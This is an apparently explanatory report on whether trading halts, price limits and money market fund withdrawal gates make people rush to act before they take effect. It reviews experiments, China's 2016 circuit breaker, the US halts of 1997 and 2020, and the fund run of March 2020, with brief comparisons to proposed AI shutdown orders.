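In three of the markets, a large price move could close trading for the rest of the period. In another three it could stop trading for 30 seconds, and in the last three trading was never interrupted. After any trade at a price more than 5 percent from a reference level, an experimenter drew a card that gave a 50 percent chance of a halt. The chance rose to 90 percent at 10 percent or more from that level. Traders could therefore see that a halt was becoming more likely, but could not know exactly when it would come.

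The researchers found that the threat of closure made people trade faster. Markets facing closure averaged 0.0427 trades per second while open, compared with 0.0312 under temporary halts and 0.0308 with no halts. The increase was clearest in the middle period, when some traders knew more than others. In a questionnaire afterwards, one participant in a closure market wrote that the "possibility of interruption made me aggressive". No participants facing 30-second halts reported trading earlier, and several said the pause gave them time to think.

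But other averages in the same paper cast doubt on how much faster they traded. Markets facing closure averaged 2.78 trades and 88 seconds open per period, or 0.0316 trades per second. The same calculation gives 0.0308 both for temporary halts and for no halts, so the difference almost disappears. The two methods give different results because a closure always comes straight after a trade. A period that closed after one quick trade has a very high trading rate, and averaging the rates gives it as much weight as a period that ran the full three minutes.

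Ackert and colleagues report in a footnote that their conclusions held when they counted only the trades before the first interruption. Counting this way should make the comparison between closures and temporary halts fairer, but not the comparison with uninterrupted markets. The questionnaire answers also suggest that some traders hurried. Still, the headline figures overstate the experiment's evidence of a rush.

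It also found no significant difference across the three rules in traders' profits or in the gap between the trading price and the certificates' expected value. Under every rule, prices strayed furthest from that value when some traders had private information. If traders did rush, this did not measurably worsen prices, and it is unclear whether it made closures more likely.

The same team ran a second experiment, published in 2005, in which traders were unsure whether anyone had private information, and in some periods nobody did. According to the Government Office for Science review, which Ackert wrote, the researchers this time found no sign that people traded early. However, temporary halts appeared to move prices further from the certificates' true value. Ackert suggests that a pause may give people time to dwell on irrelevant price moves and convince themselves that somebody has private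 information. Traders could not submit bids during these halts, so the experiment did not test the kind of halt that Greenwald and Stein had in mind.

### An experiment on market runs

In those markets, nobody had a pressing reason to sell before the others did. In a run, people sell because they expect other people to sell. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) examines halts as a remedy for runs in share markets and calls them "ill-understood and understudied".

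In *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, Magnani and Munro (2018) created runs in a laboratory with 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The students played in groups of four, and each began a round with one asset. The first to sell received 8 points, the next 6, then 4, then 2. Each round ended without warning after about 32 seconds on average. In half the rounds, anyone still holding an asset at the end received 20 points. In the other half, the remaining holders had to sell at whatever prices were left.

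Every four seconds the group saw a signal about which kind of round it was in. Each signal was right 67.5 percent of the time in some sessions and 53 percent in others. Some sessions also had a halt, which could happen once per round. If two players tried to sell within three seconds of each other, only the first sale went through, and selling stopped for ten seconds.

The players did best as a group if they all waited, since anyone who sold in a good round gave up a payment of 20. But each wanted to sell before the others if the round was bad. A player who expects to sell last in a bad round, and so receive 2, gains nothing by waiting instead of selling at once for 8 when the chance of a bad round, q, reaches 67 percent, the solution to 20(1 − q) + 2q = 8. For a player who expects the others to wait too, and so to receive 5 on average in a bad round, the figure is 80 percent. The first sale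 should therefore come when the chance is between those two figures. In the sessions without a halt, the students sold too early, with the first sale at about 58 percent with good signals and 52 percent with poor ones.

The experiment gives only weak evidence of a magnet effect. The prospect of a halt brought the first sale forward by about three seconds when signals were poor, but made no significant difference when they were good. The effect with poor signals was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when Magnani and Munro looked only at the second half of the rounds, after the students had gained experience. The prospect of a halt also didn't change how likely a bad round was when people first sold.

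The researchers measured the share of the maximum possible value that each group obtained. With good signals, halts raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and the gain persisted in the later rounds. With poor signals, halts lowered it by 5.6 points, but the loss shrank to about 2.4 points in the later rounds and was no longer statistically significant.

The likely reason is what players learned during the ten-second halt, which was long enough for two more signals. Both were right 46 percent of the time in rounds with more accurate signals and 28 percent of the time in rounds with less accurate ones. A player about to sell in a good round often saw better news and decided to wait. Halts also have a drawback when the news is bad. In one reported round, the signals during the halt raised the chance of a bad round above 95 percent, and two players rushed to sell as soon as the market reopened.

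The experiment supports a narrower case for halts, that a pause helps if people learn something useful during it. But four students with one button each are very different from a stock market, and part of the halt's effect came simply from disabling the button.

### A simulation in which nobody foresees the halt

Computer simulations let researchers compare many more rules than they could test on students. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated a market in one stock with 1,000 traders, who based their orders on the stock's underlying value, recent price trends and chance. For a fixed period in each run, 15 percent of all orders became mistaken sales at the best available price. The price fell, which set off further selling by traders trying to limit their losses.

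The researchers compared a price limit with a halt triggered by price, which they call a circuit breaker although it covers only one stock. Both rules allowed the price to move only a set amount from where it was a set number of steps earlier (the look-back). The price limit moved any order outside that range to the edge of the range, while the halt stopped all orders for a time. The researchers ran each of 35 combinations of settings 100 times. The stock was worth 10,000, and its price fell by 2,054 on average when the rules were too loose to have any effect.

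| Allowed move | Look-back in steps | Average fall with a price limit | Average fall with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 315 | 315 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 1,419 | 1,061 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,222 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 2,194 | 1,954 |

At the best-matched settings, the halt and the price limit each prevented about 85 percent of the fall. With a short look-back, the halt generally worked better. Under the price limit, sell orders piled up at the bottom of the allowed range, and each stayed there for 10,000 steps before it expired. If the range moved down before they expired, the unfilled orders remained above it and held back any recovery. When Mizuta and Yagi tested this explanation by cancelling those orders, the price limit with tight ranges performed about as well as the halt.

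These results provide little evidence about rushing, because the simulated traders follow fixed rules that don't account for a possible halt. The first of the four conditions is missing, so a magnet effect cannot occur. The set-up also favours halts, because the mistaken orders end at a fixed time and the clock keeps running during a halt. A halt therefore shortens the time in which mistakes can happen. The researchers found that halts work better, but they limit this finding to erroneous orders and single stocks.

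Even so, the price limit sometimes made the fall worse. With an allowed move of 200 and a look-back of 1,000 or 2,000 steps, the average falls were 2,194 and 2,111, both larger than under rules too loose to have an effect. The orders trapped by the limit were enough to cause these larger falls, although no trader was trying to trade before it took effect.

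## What stock market records show about rushing before a halt

Real markets involve more money and more traders than laboratory experiments, but market-wide halts are rare. The US circuit breaker stopped trading on five days from 1988 to 2020, and China's was in force for four trading days. Researchers therefore have few cases to study, and in each one prices were already falling when traders might have begun to rush.

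### China's four-day circuit breaker

The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 45 percent between June and August 2015. China's securities regulator consulted the public on a circuit breaker that September and brought it into force on 1 January 2016. If the index rose or fell 5 percent from the previous day's close, trading in shares and index futures would stop for 15 minutes. A 7 percent move would close both markets for the rest of the day.

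The index hit both thresholds on the first trading day, Monday 4 January, and again on Thursday 7 January. Accounts differ on how quickly it fell from one to the other, perhaps because only some include the 15-minute halt. Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the times to the minute in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On 4 January the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 p.m. and 7 percent at 1:33 p.m., with less than seven minutes of trading in between. On 7 January it was down 5 percent at 9:42 a.m. and 7 percent at 9:58 a.m., about a minute after trading resumed. The market closed that day after roughly 13 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule from 8 January.

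| Stage of the fall | Size of fall | Trading time | Time including the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January, opening to first halt | 5 points | 132 minutes | 132 minutes |
| 4 January, first halt to closure | 2 points | under 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 7 January, opening to first halt | 5 points | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 7 January, first halt to closure | 2 points | about 1 minute | 16 minutes |

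(A point here is 1 percent of the previous day's close, and the times leave out the lunch break.)

Counting only trading time, the index fell at least seven times as fast after the first halt as before it on 4 January, and about five times as fast on 7 January. This may reflect a rush to sell before the market closed, but the 15-minute halt also delayed some sales, which arrived together when trading resumed. If the halt is included in the time, the index fell more slowly after the halt began at 9:42 on 7 January than before it, though on 4 January it still fell about two and a half times as fast. Delayed selling could therefore explain much of the faster fall, especially on 7 January.

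### Why a fall before a halt proves little

Prices always fall just before a halt triggered by a price drop, whether or not anyone is rushing. Suppose an index moves one point up or down each minute on the toss of a fair coin, and trading stops when it is 5 points down. The last two moves before every halt are both down. The final move takes the index from 4 points down to 5. The move before it must have taken the index from 3 points down to 4, because trading would already have stopped if the index had been 5 points down. The pattern appears because we are looking only at the occasions that ended in a halt.

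A better test takes every occasion when the index was down 4 points, including those when it recovered, and counts how often the next move was down. If each move were a fair coin flip, half would be down. If traders were rushing to sell before a halt, the share would be higher and would rise as the index neared the threshold.

Even that test can mislead, because falling prices in real markets tend to keep falling, a pattern called momentum. A fall can force investors who have borrowed money to sell, or frighten others into selling, even when no halt is expected, as in 1987. To find a magnet effect, researchers have to show that prices near a threshold behave differently than they do after an equally large fall with no threshold nearby.

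### Evidence for and against a magnet effect in China

Jian and colleagues ran both kinds of test on index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. They divided the four trading days into minutes and dropped everything after each day's first halt, which left 624 minutes. They then tested whether the distance to the 5 percent threshold in each minute predicted what the price did next.

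Even when the index was within one point of the threshold for a halt, the futures price was about as likely to rise as to fall in the next minute. Ordinary volatility didn't increase significantly near the threshold either. But price jumps, which are sudden moves too large for normal volatility to explain, became more likely. Each point closer to the threshold raised the chance of a jump in a given minute by about 1.2 percentage points, a large increase compared with the average chance of 1.6 percent.

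Trading volume also rose as the threshold approached, while the number of contracts on offer at the best prices stayed about the same. That fits a rush, in which more people want to trade immediately but the number willing to take the other side doesn't increase.

The result on jumps depends on very few events. The researchers found ten jumps in the 624 minutes, some of them upward, and tried to explain them with a statistical model that had 15 variables, so a couple of unusual minutes could change the result. They found a stronger link when they repeated the test on downward jumps alone, but they had to loosen their definition of a jump to have enough cases.

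Jian and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in five trading days of June 2015, when the index twice fell more than 5 percent and China had no circuit breaker. Jumps again became more common as the index neared a fall of 5 percent, but the link was weaker and not statistically significant. They conclude that the circuit breaker probably explains the stronger link in January, but they did not test whether the link differed between the two periods. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in five. For futures on the SSE 50, an index of 50 large Shanghai companies, the link was stronger in June than in January, though it was not significant in either month.

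Other studies of the same days also disagree. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to information and contributed to volatility and speculation. They link the magnet effect near the thresholds to an imbalance between buyers and sellers and to some traders knowing more than others. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, list two earlier studies that used intraday data from 2016. Wong and colleagues found a magnet effect in the index and in individual shares, but Hao, who compared changes in the affected market with changes in a comparison group, found none.

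None of this settles what happened while the index was down between 5 and 7 percent, the part of the episode that did most to discredit the rule. Jian and colleagues left those minutes out because the first halt might have distorted them. Another team examined that range and found no magnet effect, but its data came from 2015, before the rule existed. That year the CSI 300 spent 1,767 minutes at least 5 percent above or below the previous close, about 3 percent of all trading time. The team predicted the index's position in each minute from its position in the three minutes before, then checked whether being between 5 and 7 percent down made a further fall more likely. The effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

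The team took this as evidence that China still needed a circuit breaker. But data from a year without one cannot show how people trade when they expect a halt. The result does show that a 5 percent fall had no strong tendency to reach 7 percent through momentum alone. That makes momentum a less convincing explanation for January 2016, when the index fell 5 percent twice and reached 7 percent both times. Two occasions are very few, though, and both came after a halt had delayed selling for 15 minutes.

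Investors also had other reasons to sell that week. A survey published on the morning of 4 January showed Chinese manufacturing shrinking, and the central bank set a lower rate for the yuan on 7 January, so Jian and colleagues' claim that no major economic news arrived while the rule was in force seems too strong. A six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was also due to end on 8 January, which gave other investors a reason to sell first. The circuit breaker may well have made the selling worse, but the data can't show how much of the selling would have happened without it.

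### The first US halts, in October 1997

The US circuit breaker first stopped trading on 27 October 1997, during a sell-off that had started in Asia. At that time, a fall of 350 points in the Dow Jones Industrial Average stopped trading for 30 minutes. A fall of 550 points stopped it for an hour, or for the rest of the day if it came in the last hour of trading. Share prices had risen so far that 350 points was only 4.54 percent of the index, a fall the market had reached on 11 days since 1945.

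The Dow reached the first threshold at 2:36 p.m. and trading resumed at 3:06. By 3:30 the index had reached the second threshold, and the market closed half an hour early. That afternoon therefore allows a comparison between a short halt and a closure for the day.

SEC staff reconstructed the trading for *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) and interviewed the 12 most active brokerage firms and three mutual fund groups. They found mixed evidence that traders rushed to sell before the first halt. A few firms said institutions had sold more, and more often, to get their trades in before the halt, and several said buyers had pulled back. But the Dow had come within seven points of the threshold for a halt at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points. When it fell again, its steepest one-minute drop came 20 minutes before the halt, and trading volume did not surge just before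 the halt.

Some of the largest computerised traders could not have rushed to trade before a halt. They told the staff that they had not built the possibility of a halt into their trading models and had no time to do so that afternoon. They therefore did not meet the first condition for a magnet effect, which is that people foresee the halt and act on it.

Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000), in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, used orders to separate a magnet effect from momentum. They compared three half-hours from the same afternoon for 100 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. In the first, the Dow was falling but still well above the threshold. The second ended with the near miss at 1:59 p.m., and the third ended with the halt. If traders were responding to the threshold and not just to falling prices, the last minutes of the second and third half-hours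 should differ from the first.

Orders to sell at any price became more numerous in the last nine minutes before both the near miss and the halt. But Goldstein and Kavajecz found a similar burst in the first half-hour, when such orders were also larger on average. The clearest sign of a magnet effect was that people cancelled significantly larger orders to buy at a stated price in those last nine minutes, while nothing similar happened in the first half-hour. The researchers describe this as consistent with a magnet effect, but warn that such signs are hard to tell apart from the extra activity of any steep fall.

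Those cancellations differ from the rush in most theories, in which sellers hurry to get out before the halt. A buyer who cancels an order isn't trying to get out, but the price falls further because fewer buyers remain. The 30-minute pause didn't bring these buyers back. Goldstein and Kavajecz found that traders cancelled more orders than they placed, and the number of stocks with no standing buy orders at a stated price rose from 4 to 15 out of 100. This is evidence against the hope, from Greenwald and Stein's model, that a pause draws buyers in. But some buyers may have been waiting with brokers on the trading floor, whose orders the data didn't cover.

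The second threshold produced stronger signs of a rush. Nearly every firm told SEC staff that this threshold had a strong magnet effect, but the firms couldn't say how much of the effect came from the threshold itself and how much from traders realising that the day's trading would end early. Shares in the S&P 500 fell by 0.03 percent a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt, and by 0.10 percent a minute after trading resumed. The staff also thought that some sellers had moved to the futures market because trades went through faster there, as people would if they were rushing to sell before trading stopped.

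As in China, though, part of this speed may have come from selling that the first halt had delayed. Averaged over the 54 minutes from 2:36 to 3:30, the fall was about 0.04 percent a minute, not much faster than before. Prices also did not keep falling faster as the second threshold approached. The sharpest drops came around 3:12 and 3:24, and the fall slowed just before the market closed. The staff concluded only that the second threshold may have had some magnet effect.

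The next day the Dow fell for another half-hour and then rose to finish 4.71 percent higher. Such a rebound would be expected if a rush had pushed prices too low, but Goldstein and Kavajecz offer another explanation. Many orders had expired overnight, and traders were slow to replace them. The remaining offers to sell were far above the current price, so the price rose quickly when buyers returned.

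### The four halts of March 2020

By 2020 the US rule had its current thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 percent. The exchanges set out how the four halts unfolded in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021):

| Date | Index down 7 percent at | Trading time before the halt | Day's largest fall | Fall at close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | about 4 minutes | 8.0% | 7.6% |
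| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | about 6 minutes | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 1 second | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | nearly 3.5 hours | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The first three halts provide little evidence about rushing, because most of the selling happened before the market opened. On each of those mornings, S&P 500 futures had already fallen by their 5 percent overnight limit. On 16 March, trading stopped before most shares in the index had completed their opening auctions.

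The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices in March seemed to speed up toward the threshold, a possible sign of a magnet effect. At the opening, however, the index includes each share's new price only once that share starts trading. If shares open below the previous day's close, the index can therefore drop quickly just because more of them have started trading.

The halt of 18 March is a much better test. Prices had been sliding since about 10:45 a.m., so traders had two hours to anticipate the halt. If buyers had been backing away, as they did in 1997, the number of shares that traders were offering to buy or sell at the best available prices should have shrunk. The MWCB Working Group found that between 12:50 and 12:55 p.m. this number was close to its January level for most types of security. Prices were more volatile than usual in those minutes, but that could happen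 on any bad day, with or without a rush to trade before a halt.

The group concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent, partly because the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because an index that a rush has pushed to a threshold can still keep falling afterwards for good reasons. Better evidence comes from two days when the index came close to a threshold and then turned back. It fell 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching 7, and 12.18 percent on 16 March without reaching 13.

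The group was also judging its own members' rule, and two near misses is a small sample. But there was some evidence that minds could change. In 2016, a subcommittee advising the SEC cited China when it recommended raising the first threshold to 10 percent. After seeing the data from March 2020, the one person who sat on both the subcommittee and the group agreed that the data gave no reason to raise it.

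The WFE, the exchanges' global trade body, studied trades and price quotes from the same four days and reached a similar view. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. After trading resumed, returns steadied on average and selling pressure eased. This research also comes from the exchanges' side, but it did examine what traders did around the halts.

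*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* examines what followed the halts. Right after trading reopened, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But more shares changed hands, and buyers returned, particularly to the stocks that had fallen hardest. The 1997 halt had failed to attract such buyers. The paper concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market, but this conclusion doesn't address whether traders had rushed beforehand.

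The main evidence on the other side comes from Chen and colleagues, whose model predicts a magnet effect. As Vereckey describes, they used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, rather than just the few actual halts, and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As that distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises, and trading volume went up.

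This method uses far more data than four halts provide, and the results match the model. But before the day's first halt, the distance to the threshold is 7 percent minus the day's fall, and markets generally become busier and more volatile as they fall. A pattern that depends on the distance to a halt is therefore hard to distinguish from one that depends on how far the market has fallen. The findings are also compatible with the WFE's, since a market can be more volatile near a threshold even if traders hold back in the last moments before trading stops.

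### Price limits on individual stocks

Researchers can study many more cases of price limits than of market-wide halts, because single stocks reach their daily limits far more often than whole markets stop. Sifat and Mohamad list 33 studies of the magnet effect, most of them on individual stocks. By their count, 21 found an effect and 12 did not.

The best-known finding that price limits attract prices comes from Cho and colleagues, who used intraday data on Taiwanese shares from 1998 and 1999. They modelled each price change from the previous three, which is one way to account for momentum, and let volatility vary over time. They found that prices were still drawn toward the limit after allowing for the tendency of a falling price to keep falling.

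By contrast, Wan and colleagues found that limits mildly repelled the prices of Chinese shares. They used intraday data from 2000 to 2011 and a logistic regression, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome such as a stock reaching its limit. Limits could have this effect if traders hold back to avoid triggering them, as large traders do in one of Subrahmanyam's models. The survey also describes work by Brogaard and Roshak on the 2,000 largest US stocks, which found price patterns that fit this explanation after US exchanges introduced limits in 2010.

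The survey offers little evidence that the results differ because of differences between Taiwan and China. Of the nine Chinese studies it lists, four found a magnet effect and five did not, while the four Taiwanese studies split three to one. Wu and colleagues studied Chinese shares over the same years as Wan and colleagues, but used a different kind of regression and found a magnet effect. Researchers can therefore reach opposite answers about the same shares under the same rule, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from their methods.

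Studies disagree partly because they count different things as a magnet effect. Some look for faster price changes, others for larger orders, more cancellations or more volume. Jian and colleagues would have reported no effect in China if they had looked only at price direction and volatility. Sifat and Mohamad also blame daily closing prices, which can't show what traders did in the minutes before a limit. But the type of data doesn't explain the split, since 14 of the 21 studies with intraday data found an effect, as did 7 of the 12 with daily data.

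The count of 21 to 12 also makes the evidence look firmer than it is. The survey lists Goldstein and Kavajecz as finding a magnet effect but omits their warning that it was hard to separate from a falling market. It also lists a 2019 study of Malaysian shares that Sifat and Mohamad co-wrote as finding the effect, although in the survey's text they cite that study as evidence that limits mildly repel prices. Sifat and Mohamad say that researchers are far from a consensus, partly because most studies have no good way to show what prices would have done without a limit.

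### Which markets show the effect

The survey's results differ most clearly between shares and futures. Nineteen of the 28 studies of shares found a magnet effect, compared with two of the five studies of commodity, bond and share-index futures. Arak and Cook, for example, found that limits mildly repelled prices in US Treasury bond futures on mornings after large overnight price changes.

Sifat and Mohamad point out that futures have close substitutes. A trader who can't sell one contract can often sell another that moves with it, so traders lose less when a limit stops them and have less reason to hurry. In China in 2016, traders had few such substitutes because the halt covered index futures as well as shares. That may be why Jian and colleagues found signs of a rush in a type of market that usually shows none.

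A market's wealth or maturity is a poorer guide to whether traders will rush before a halt. The survey lists evidence of rushing from New York, London and Nasdaq, and evidence against it from Germany, Spain and Tunisia. Inexperienced traders may well be quicker to panic, though, and Wang and colleagues stress that individual investors dominate trading in China.

The length of the halt seems to matter more, as theory predicts. In 1997 the firms that were not concerned by a 30-minute pause described a strong pull toward the threshold that would end the day's trading, although they couldn't say how much of that pull was due to the early close. China's two fastest falls also came as the market approached a closure for the day, whereas there was little sign of a rush before the 15-minute US halts of March 2020. An AI shutdown order with no end date would be more like these closures than the short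 pauses.

This pattern has two weaknesses. A market reaches its second threshold only after it has fallen a long way and already halted once, so longer closures happen in worse conditions. And the positive studies from London and Nasdaq covered stocks whose trading pauses for only about five minutes.

The S&P 500 has never fallen 20 percent in a day under the current rule, so the day-long closure is untested in the US and may remain so for a long time. The MWCB Working Group declined to say whether the 20 percent threshold has a magnet effect because it lacked data. Korea's ten halts in 2026 may provide better evidence on shorter halts, since they outnumber those the US rule produced between 1988 and 2020.

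## Withdrawal limits in money market funds and the run of March 2020

In March 2020, when the US stock market had four short halts, some money market funds could suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days. None did, but investors withdrew tens of billions of dollars, and several studies conclude that they left partly because they feared losing access to their money.

A money market fund pools investors' cash and lends it for short periods. Investors can withdraw their money on any business day, so companies and households use the funds much like bank accounts, although the funds have no government insurance. Government funds lend almost entirely to the US government or to borrowers who pledge its debt as collateral. Prime funds also lend to banks and companies. These loans usually pay more, but in a crisis the fund may be unable to sell them quickly at a fair price.

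This weakness showed in September 2008, when one prime fund wrote off debt of the failed bank Lehman Brothers and investors then withdrew more than $300 billion from prime funds within days, according to Cipriani and La Spada's *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs* (2020).

### The 30 percent rule

In 2010 the SEC began requiring funds to keep at least 30 percent of their money in weekly liquid assets (cash, government debt and other assets that turn into cash within a week). In July 2014 it voted 3 to 2 to tie withdrawal limits to that minimum, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reported. If a prime fund fell below 30 percent, its board could charge a fee of up to 2 percent on withdrawals, impose a redemption gate (a temporary ban on withdrawals), or both. A gate could last up to ten business days in any 90-day period. The rule took effect in October 2016.

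The SEC hoped that a gate would give investors time to cool off, as regulators had hoped circuit breakers would. But a circuit breaker halts trading automatically at its threshold, while the 30 percent threshold only allowed a fund's board to impose a gate. The SEC left boards "fairly wide discretion" over when to impose a gate and when to lift it, according to the National Law Review. In this respect, the rule is closer to the discretionary shutdown orders in the House bill on AI than to a circuit breaker.

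Investors largely discounted that discretion. Funds had to publish their weekly liquid assets every day, so anyone could see how close a fund was to 30 percent. The Investment Company Institute, the trade body for American funds, later heard from its members that many institutional investors had read the board's option as a requirement, and it called the threshold a "hair-trigger".

Withdrawals could also push a fund toward the 30 percent threshold. In late 2019 a typical prime fund for institutions held 42 percent of its money in weekly liquid assets. If such a fund had $100 and paid out $17 from those assets, it would have $25 of them left out of $83, or about 30 percent. A fund that started at 35 percent would reach that level after paying out only $7.

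### A warning that gates could start runs

Economists had long regarded a ban on withdrawals as a cure for runs, because investors have less reason to rush out if the fund never has to sell its loans at a loss to pay those who leave. Three months before the SEC's vote, Cipriani, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs*, warned that the mere possibility of such a ban could start a run that would not otherwise happen.

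To illustrate their model, suppose 100 investors each put $1 into a fund. Twenty will need their money on day 1, 30 on day 2, and 50 can wait until day 3. The fund keeps $50 in cash and lends out the other $50 until day 3. If it has to sell a loan early, it gets only 90 cents on the dollar.

On day 1, 16 of the 80 investors who don't yet need their money learn that the loans have become risky. Each dollar lent will pay back either $1.02 or 95 cents. These 16 won't find out until day 2 which it will be, or whether they need their cash that day.

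Without a gate, investors lose nothing by waiting. If the news is bad, they can still take out a full dollar on day 2, because the fund will sell some loans to pay them. If the news is good, those who don't need the cash can stay and earn 2 cents.

A gate makes waiting risky. If the news is bad, 30 people who need their money and 10 informed investors who would rather leave will ask for it on day 2. The fund has $30 in cash left and closes the gate when that runs out. Each of the 40 therefore has a one in four chance of having to wait until day 3 and getting 95 cents, an average loss of 1.25 cents. If the news is good, an informed investor has a five in eight chance of not needing the cash and earning 2 cents, an average gain of 1.25 cents. Leaving on day 1 is the better choice if good news is less likely than bad. The advantage of leaving is greater for anyone who would be harmed by getting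 the money late.

The 16 people who leave early also take $16 of the cash that the fund was keeping for day 2. That leaves $14 for the 24 other people who will each need a dollar that day, so the fund runs short even if the news is good. Leaving early therefore brings the halt closer, as must happen for there to be a magnet effect.

A board could try to prevent this by promising never to close the gate, but investors would have good reason to doubt it. If the fund paid everyone who asked on day 2 after bad news, it would have to sell loans at 90 cents, and the 40 investors who stayed would end up with about 92 cents each instead of 95. A board that cares only about its own investors may well prefer to close the gate, unless the delay badly hurts those who need cash. Leaving the decision to the board therefore doesn't reassure investors who can predict what it will do.

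SEC commissioner Kara Stein raised the same concern in 2014 and added that a run on one fund could spread to others. The trade body ICI was sceptical of the theory. In *“Preemptive Runs” and Money Market Fund Gates and Fees*, its reply to the economists, it called their insight interesting but suggested that things might turn out differently in practice.

### Which funds investors left in March 2020

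Between 9 and 20 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, investors withdrew $96 billion from institutional prime funds, about 30 percent of the money in them. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared each fund's daily withdrawals with its weekly liquid assets two days earlier, the latest figure investors could see.

In the month before the run, a fund's liquid assets made no clear difference to withdrawals. During the run, a fund whose weekly liquid assets were 6.5 percentage points lower lost roughly an extra 0.9 percent of its money each day, about a third of the average daily loss. The link was stronger near the threshold. Among funds with weekly liquid assets below 40 percent, the same 6.5-point difference went with extra withdrawals of about 2 percent a day, a third more than among funds above 50 percent.

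A fund near the threshold is also short of liquid assets, which might frighten investors even if no gate were possible. To separate this fear from the fear of gates, Li and colleagues looked at daily liquid assets, the share of a fund's money that it could turn into cash overnight. The SEC had not linked this share to gates, but investors who feared that a fund would run out of cash should have watched it closely. Li and colleagues found that it did not predict withdrawals.

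Li and colleagues also looked at the run of 2008, before gates were possible. The link between liquidity and withdrawals was only about a seventh as strong then, and it did not strengthen near 30 percent. This comparison is less convincing because funds did not publish weekly liquid assets in 2008, so the researchers had to estimate them and investors could not have followed them from day to day. The researchers acknowledge that daily publication may have added to the rush in 2020.

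The 2008 run also limits how much of the 2020 run can be blamed on the rule. In 2008, too, investors withdrew about 30 percent of the money in institutional prime funds in two weeks, and they had no gates to fear. The evidence from 2020 comes from comparing funds with one another, so it explains which funds investors left better than why they ran at all. It can't show how large the run would have been under a different rule.

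### Funds with and without gates

Dollar funds based in Europe offer a better comparison, because only some could restrict withdrawals when their liquidity fell. Cipriani and La Spada compared 20 that could with nine that could not. During the run, the nine lost 1.3 percentage points less of their money to withdrawals per day. European rules let these nine hold fewer liquid assets, so they should have lost more if investors had worried only about liquidity.

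The two groups also priced their shares differently, but this is unlikely to explain the difference in withdrawals. The 20 funds with gates generally paid a fixed price, which can reward investors for leaving before a loss shows up. But American institutional funds had gates and a floating price, and they still lost 2.2 points a day more than the nine funds without gates.

Cipriani and La Spada also found that American funds with fewer liquid assets in late 2019 suffered larger withdrawals in March. A fund whose share of liquid assets was 10 percentage points lower lost an extra 1.1 percent a day. But the data covered only about 30 funds, and when two unusually liquid ones were excluded, the estimate fell to 0.8 percent and was only weakly significant.

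Dunne and Giuliana (2021), in *Do liquidity limits amplify money market fund redemptions during the COVID crisis?*, studied a wider group of European funds, including some in euros and pounds. Among funds of the main type whose boards had to consider restrictions, those near the liquidity threshold lost an extra 1 to 1.3 percent a day at the peak of the crisis. They found no significant effect in exempt funds, though few of those came close to their own liquidity minimum. From April to November, a weaker link between low liquidity and unstable withdrawals also appeared in exempt funds, so gates probably had little to do with it.

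American retail (individual) investors faced the same gate rule but seem to have ignored the threshold. Cipriani and La Spada found no link between a retail fund's liquid assets and its withdrawals. Retail funds lost 13 percent of their money to withdrawals if the company running them also ran prime funds for institutions, and 2 percent if it did not. Retail investors were apparently copying the large investors who did watch the threshold.

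Lei Li, who worked on the Federal Reserve study and is now at ICI, thinks some retail investors probably did fear gates. In *Time to Move on from Prime Money Market Fund Alarmism*, Li suggests this was because many of them invested through professionals who were following the issue.

### Other reasons for the run

Many investors needed cash in March 2020 regardless of the withdrawal rules. Lockdowns threatened the income of businesses and households, and ICI reports that both tried to protect or build up their cash. Dunne and Giuliana point to margin calls, which require investors whose trades have lost money to put up more cash. Dealers were also less able to trade the short-term company debt that prime funds hold.

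The size of a fund's investors also mattered. In Europe, funds with small investors lost less than 10 percent of their money even when their liquidity was low, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Stress in European money market funds at the outbreak of the pandemic*.

These explanations account for much of the run, but a general need for cash doesn't easily explain why investors withdrew from funds with gates faster than from funds without them. Most likely, the pandemic started the run and the fear of gates made it worse for funds near the threshold.

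Only one fund fell below 30 percent, reaching 27 percent. Its board imposed neither a gate nor a fee, but investors kept leaving, and the fund decided in July to close.

The Federal Reserve helped stop the run by making it easier for funds to raise cash. From 23 March it lent banks money to buy assets from prime funds. Over the next two weeks, daily flows at institutional funds improved by about 1.5 percentage points, and funds with fewer liquid assets recovered more strongly. American funds also recovered faster than similar European dollar funds that couldn't use the programme, so calmer markets don't fully explain the improvement.

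### Why the SEC removed gates in 2023

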